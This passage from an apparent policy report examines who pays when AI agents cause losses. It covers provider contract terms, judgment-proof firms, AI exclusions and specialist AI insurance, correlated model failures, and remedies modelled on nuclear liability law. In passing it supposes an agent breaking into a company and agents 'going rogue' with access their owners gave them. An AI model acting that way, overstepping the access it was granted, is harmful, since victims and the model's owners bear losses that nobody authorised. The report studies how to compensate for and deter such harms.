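The hotel isn't a party to OpenAI's contract, so the $50,000 limit doesn't bind it. If the law gives the hotel a claim against OpenAI, it can seek the full $2 million.

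That protection may be weaker for a stranger with a ChatGPT account. American users agree to take any dispute relating to OpenAI's services to private arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days, and they give up the right to join a class action. OpenAI could argue that these terms cover harm done by another customer's agent. Disney made a similar argument in 2024 against a man who sued over his wife's death after a restaurant meal, citing his streaming account, but withdrew it after public criticism. A court might well reject OpenAI's argument.

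Customers accept these terms mainly because they have little choice. An hour of a lawyer's time would probably cost more than a year's subscription at $240, and the provider wouldn't negotiate over that amount anyway. Loyal Agents, a project on AI agents and consumers, surveyed four consumer AI products and found that the paid versions divided the risk between provider and customer in largely the same way as the free ones.

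IMDA's working group worried that each firm in the chain could warn that agents behave unpredictably and so pass the risk to the next, until it reached the end user. Some countries' laws restrict such disclaimers. The group also suggested studying simpler ways to resolve disputes, which could help people whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit.

The standard terms can therefore leave the travel company paying for a flaw in the model that it could not see or fix, as well as for its own carelessness.

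### A firm with $5 million and a $500 million risk

Moving the cost to a small company works only if it can pay. A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Suppose a system provider with $5 million in assets sells an agent that has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss this year. The expected harm is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million. But the provider can lose at most $5 million, so its expected payment is only 1% of that, or $50,000. Victims bear the other $4.95 million of expected harm.

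A $1 million safeguard that cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm. But the provider has only $5 million at stake, so the safeguard would save it just $25,000 and it wouldn't buy it. The provider would need about $200 million at stake for the safeguard to be worth its price. Strict liability wouldn't change this, because the provider can't pay the full damages whichever rule the court applies.

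A larger company can create the same problem deliberately by selling its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets. Even the largest developers would be judgment-proof in a sufficiently bad disaster. In Weil's example, an AI system kills a million people, and the liability would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

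Until recently, insurers often covered harm from AI without meaning to, because their policies didn't mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" with the hacking losses that insurers unintentionally covered about twenty years ago. Insurers responded by excluding hacking from general policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

The same thing has started to happen with AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that a lawyer who handles insurance disputes has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the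 exclusions.

General liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses, so even without an AI exclusion they would do little for a hotel that lost money through wrongful cancellations. Professional liability insurance, which covers costly mistakes in a firm's services, matters more for agents. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading there too.

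Erin Kenneally told Hinton (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026) that insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if they need better evidence, but the spread of the exclusions supports her general point.

*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that cyber insurers are generally clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. QBE, for example, still covers an ordinary cyber incident if AI led to it. Cases are more difficult when an agent causes a loss while using access its owner gave it, because there may be no attacker or break-in. Some insurers may not treat a costly decision by a properly working agent as a cyber incident.

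Cyber policies also pay for the policyholder's own investigation and repairs. If an agent breaks into an insured company, that company's insurer may pay first and then try to recover the money from whoever ran the agent. If the insurer can't recover it, potential victims eventually bear the cost through higher premiums.

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL cover risks such as false output and poor model performance. AIUC, a start-up that insures agents, developed a safety standard called AIUC-1. The voice software company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain a policy based on it, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. ElevenLabs says businesses can now insure against, for example, an agent giving a customer incorrect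 information.

Another start-up, Harbor, raised $10 million in October 2026. It plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Insurers may also start asking how much agents can spend without approval. The insurance broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions could change how insurers assess and price risk (Snape, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, 2026).

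Insurers rarely publish their prices, and the coverage limits they have published are modest. Armilla has advertised cover of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million, which is only a tenth of the $500 million loss in the example. Snape (2026) says in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that separate AI policies are becoming more common, but that much of the risk still falls across several older kinds of insurance. A company may have to buy several policies and could still have a gap between them.

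Liability insurance also pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If a website's owner has no legal claim for an hour of wasted staff time, the provider's insurer won't pay for that hour.

### Whether insurers make agents safer

Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", and that insurers can require customers to take particular precautions. This is plausible, but Kvist sells the insurance, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of accident rates for insured and uninsured agents.

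Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether insurance reduces harm. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks after Michigan closed a public fund that had paid for clean-ups. Owners then had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by more than 20%. But *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) found that compulsory car insurance led to more deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care.

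The difference may depend on what an insurer can observe. It can check a tank's age and construction, but traditionally it couldn't watch how somebody drove. Agents could be more like tanks, because an insurer can test them and read their logs. But if a provider changes its model every month, its agents would need frequent retesting, because earlier results might no longer apply.

### When one model fails everywhere

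Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. An insurer should expect ten claims, costing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims is only about 0.2%, so $20 million would almost always be enough.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model and a fault would affect them all at once. The average yearly loss is still $10 million, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The insurer's $20 million would then cover only 2% of the claims. To pay them in full, it would need close to $1 billion available. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for risking that money, the insurer would have to collect about $60 million in premiums, or $60,000 per firm instead of $10,000 for the same average loss.

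Real failures would usually fall between these extremes, because firms give their agents different tools and permissions. But correlated failures are a realistic concern. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and had insured only 10–20% of that loss. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for losses that a single AI model or platform causes at many organisations.

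Insurers could limit how many users of any one model they cover, but that would be difficult when a few developers supply most of the market. They also have few past claims to help them estimate how often a shared model might fail. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for the US government to help develop an AI insurance market.

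### Four ways to make sure somebody can pay

A government could require insurance, set a minimum level of assets, make a richer company liable or create a guarantee fund. These remedies would affect the $5 million provider very differently:

| Remedy | Who pays for the $500 million loss | Effect on the provider's care | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Its insurer, up to the policy limit | Strong if the premium reflects safety | Insurers may not sell enough cover |
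| Minimum assets | The provider, up to what it owns | Strong, since it has more to lose | Excludes small firms |
| Liability for the developer | The developer | Depends on how closely the developer checks | Developers may refuse small customers |
| Guarantee fund | Other firms in the industry | Weak if everyone pays the same | Careful firms subsidise careless ones |

Full cover would cost the provider roughly $5 million a year, before the insurer's expenses. That is as much as all the provider's assets, so it would have to make the agent safer or stop selling it. If the insurer could verify the $1 million safeguard, it could cut the premium by about $2.5 million, which would give the provider a good reason to buy the safeguard that a uniform premium would not. Since no insurer seems to advertise $500 million of cover for agents, a rule requiring it today would amount to a ban.

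A minimum asset requirement doesn't depend on an insurer's judgment. A $200 million minimum would be just enough to make the safeguard worthwhile, but it would shut out almost every start-up, including those whose agents could never cause a large loss. The requirement should therefore depend on what an agent can do, and a start-up whose agent only books restaurant tables might need very little.

One advantage of making the developer liable for what a small provider can't pay is that the money already exists. Liability would also give the developer a reason to check who uses its model. The provider might have agreed to indemnify the developer, but an indemnity from a firm with $5 million is worth at most $5 million. Some developers would respond by raising prices or requiring their customers to buy insurance, and others might stop selling to small firms. This remedy wouldn't work well for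 a free model whose developer had little money.

Guarantee funds are better at compensating victims than at preventing harm. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. Its money comes from motor insurers, and so ultimately from insured drivers. A similar fund could pay people harmed by AI agents when the provider is bankrupt or cannot be identified. It should recover what it can from the firm responsible and charge riskier firms more. The Michigan study suggests that a fund that doesn't charge according to risk can leave its members less careful than private insurance would.

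None of these remedies fully deals with a disaster that would bankrupt everyone involved. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that an AI system could have caused an uninsurable one. If there were ten such near misses for every disaster, a company that could pay $50 million each time would have the right incentive to prevent a $500 million disaster. This works only if near misses are common enough and courts can recognise them. Some American states, including California, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a small firm there would still have too little to lose.

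### Nuclear liability in the United States

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines several of these remedies. Before it passed, insurers wouldn't sell enough cover for a reactor accident, and companies didn't want to build reactors without that cover.

The operator of each large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance, up from $450 million before 2024. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes to a shared second layer. Each operator pays at most about $158 million per reactor for each accident, plus 5% if needed for legal costs, and no more than about $25 million per reactor in a year. With around 95 reactors taking part, the two layers together provide roughly $16 billion.

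If an accident caused $3 billion in damage, the plant's insurer would pay $500 million. The operators would share the remaining $2.5 billion, at about $26 million per reactor, and would need just over a year to pay it. The operator's cover also protects companies that designed or supplied the reactor, so victims don't have to work out who made a faulty valve. In accidents that the regulator classifies as extraordinary, operators give up most defences, including the argument that they took reasonable care.

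The act caps the industry's liability at the total of the two layers. Congress has promised to consider further help if an accident costs more, but has not guaranteed it. The cap could easily be too low. Japan's government has estimated compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥9 trillion, or roughly $60 billion, nearly four times the American limit.

Weil mainly objects that a cap makes sense only if liability exists to compensate victims. Once damage passes $16 billion, operators have no further financial reason to keep it from getting worse. Critics also call the cap a subsidy, because the public bears a risk that the industry would otherwise have to insure. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor, although such estimates depend on guesses about very rare accidents.

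The system has had only limited testing. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the layer of cover that operators fund jointly has never paid out. The accident also led the operators to set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, partly because a disaster at one plant could harm every operator. AI developers that shared the cost of each other's accidents would have a similar reason to inspect each other's safeguards.

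If eight AI developers each promised up to $2 billion, they could provide about as much compensation as the nuclear industry does. But a nuclear accident usually happens at one site, while a fault in a widely used model could harm people in many countries on the same day. The nuclear scheme also collects most of its money after an accident, when the owners of other reactors can still sell electricity. A serious AI disaster might make customers and investors abandon several developers at once, so the developers would need to set aside some of the money in advance.
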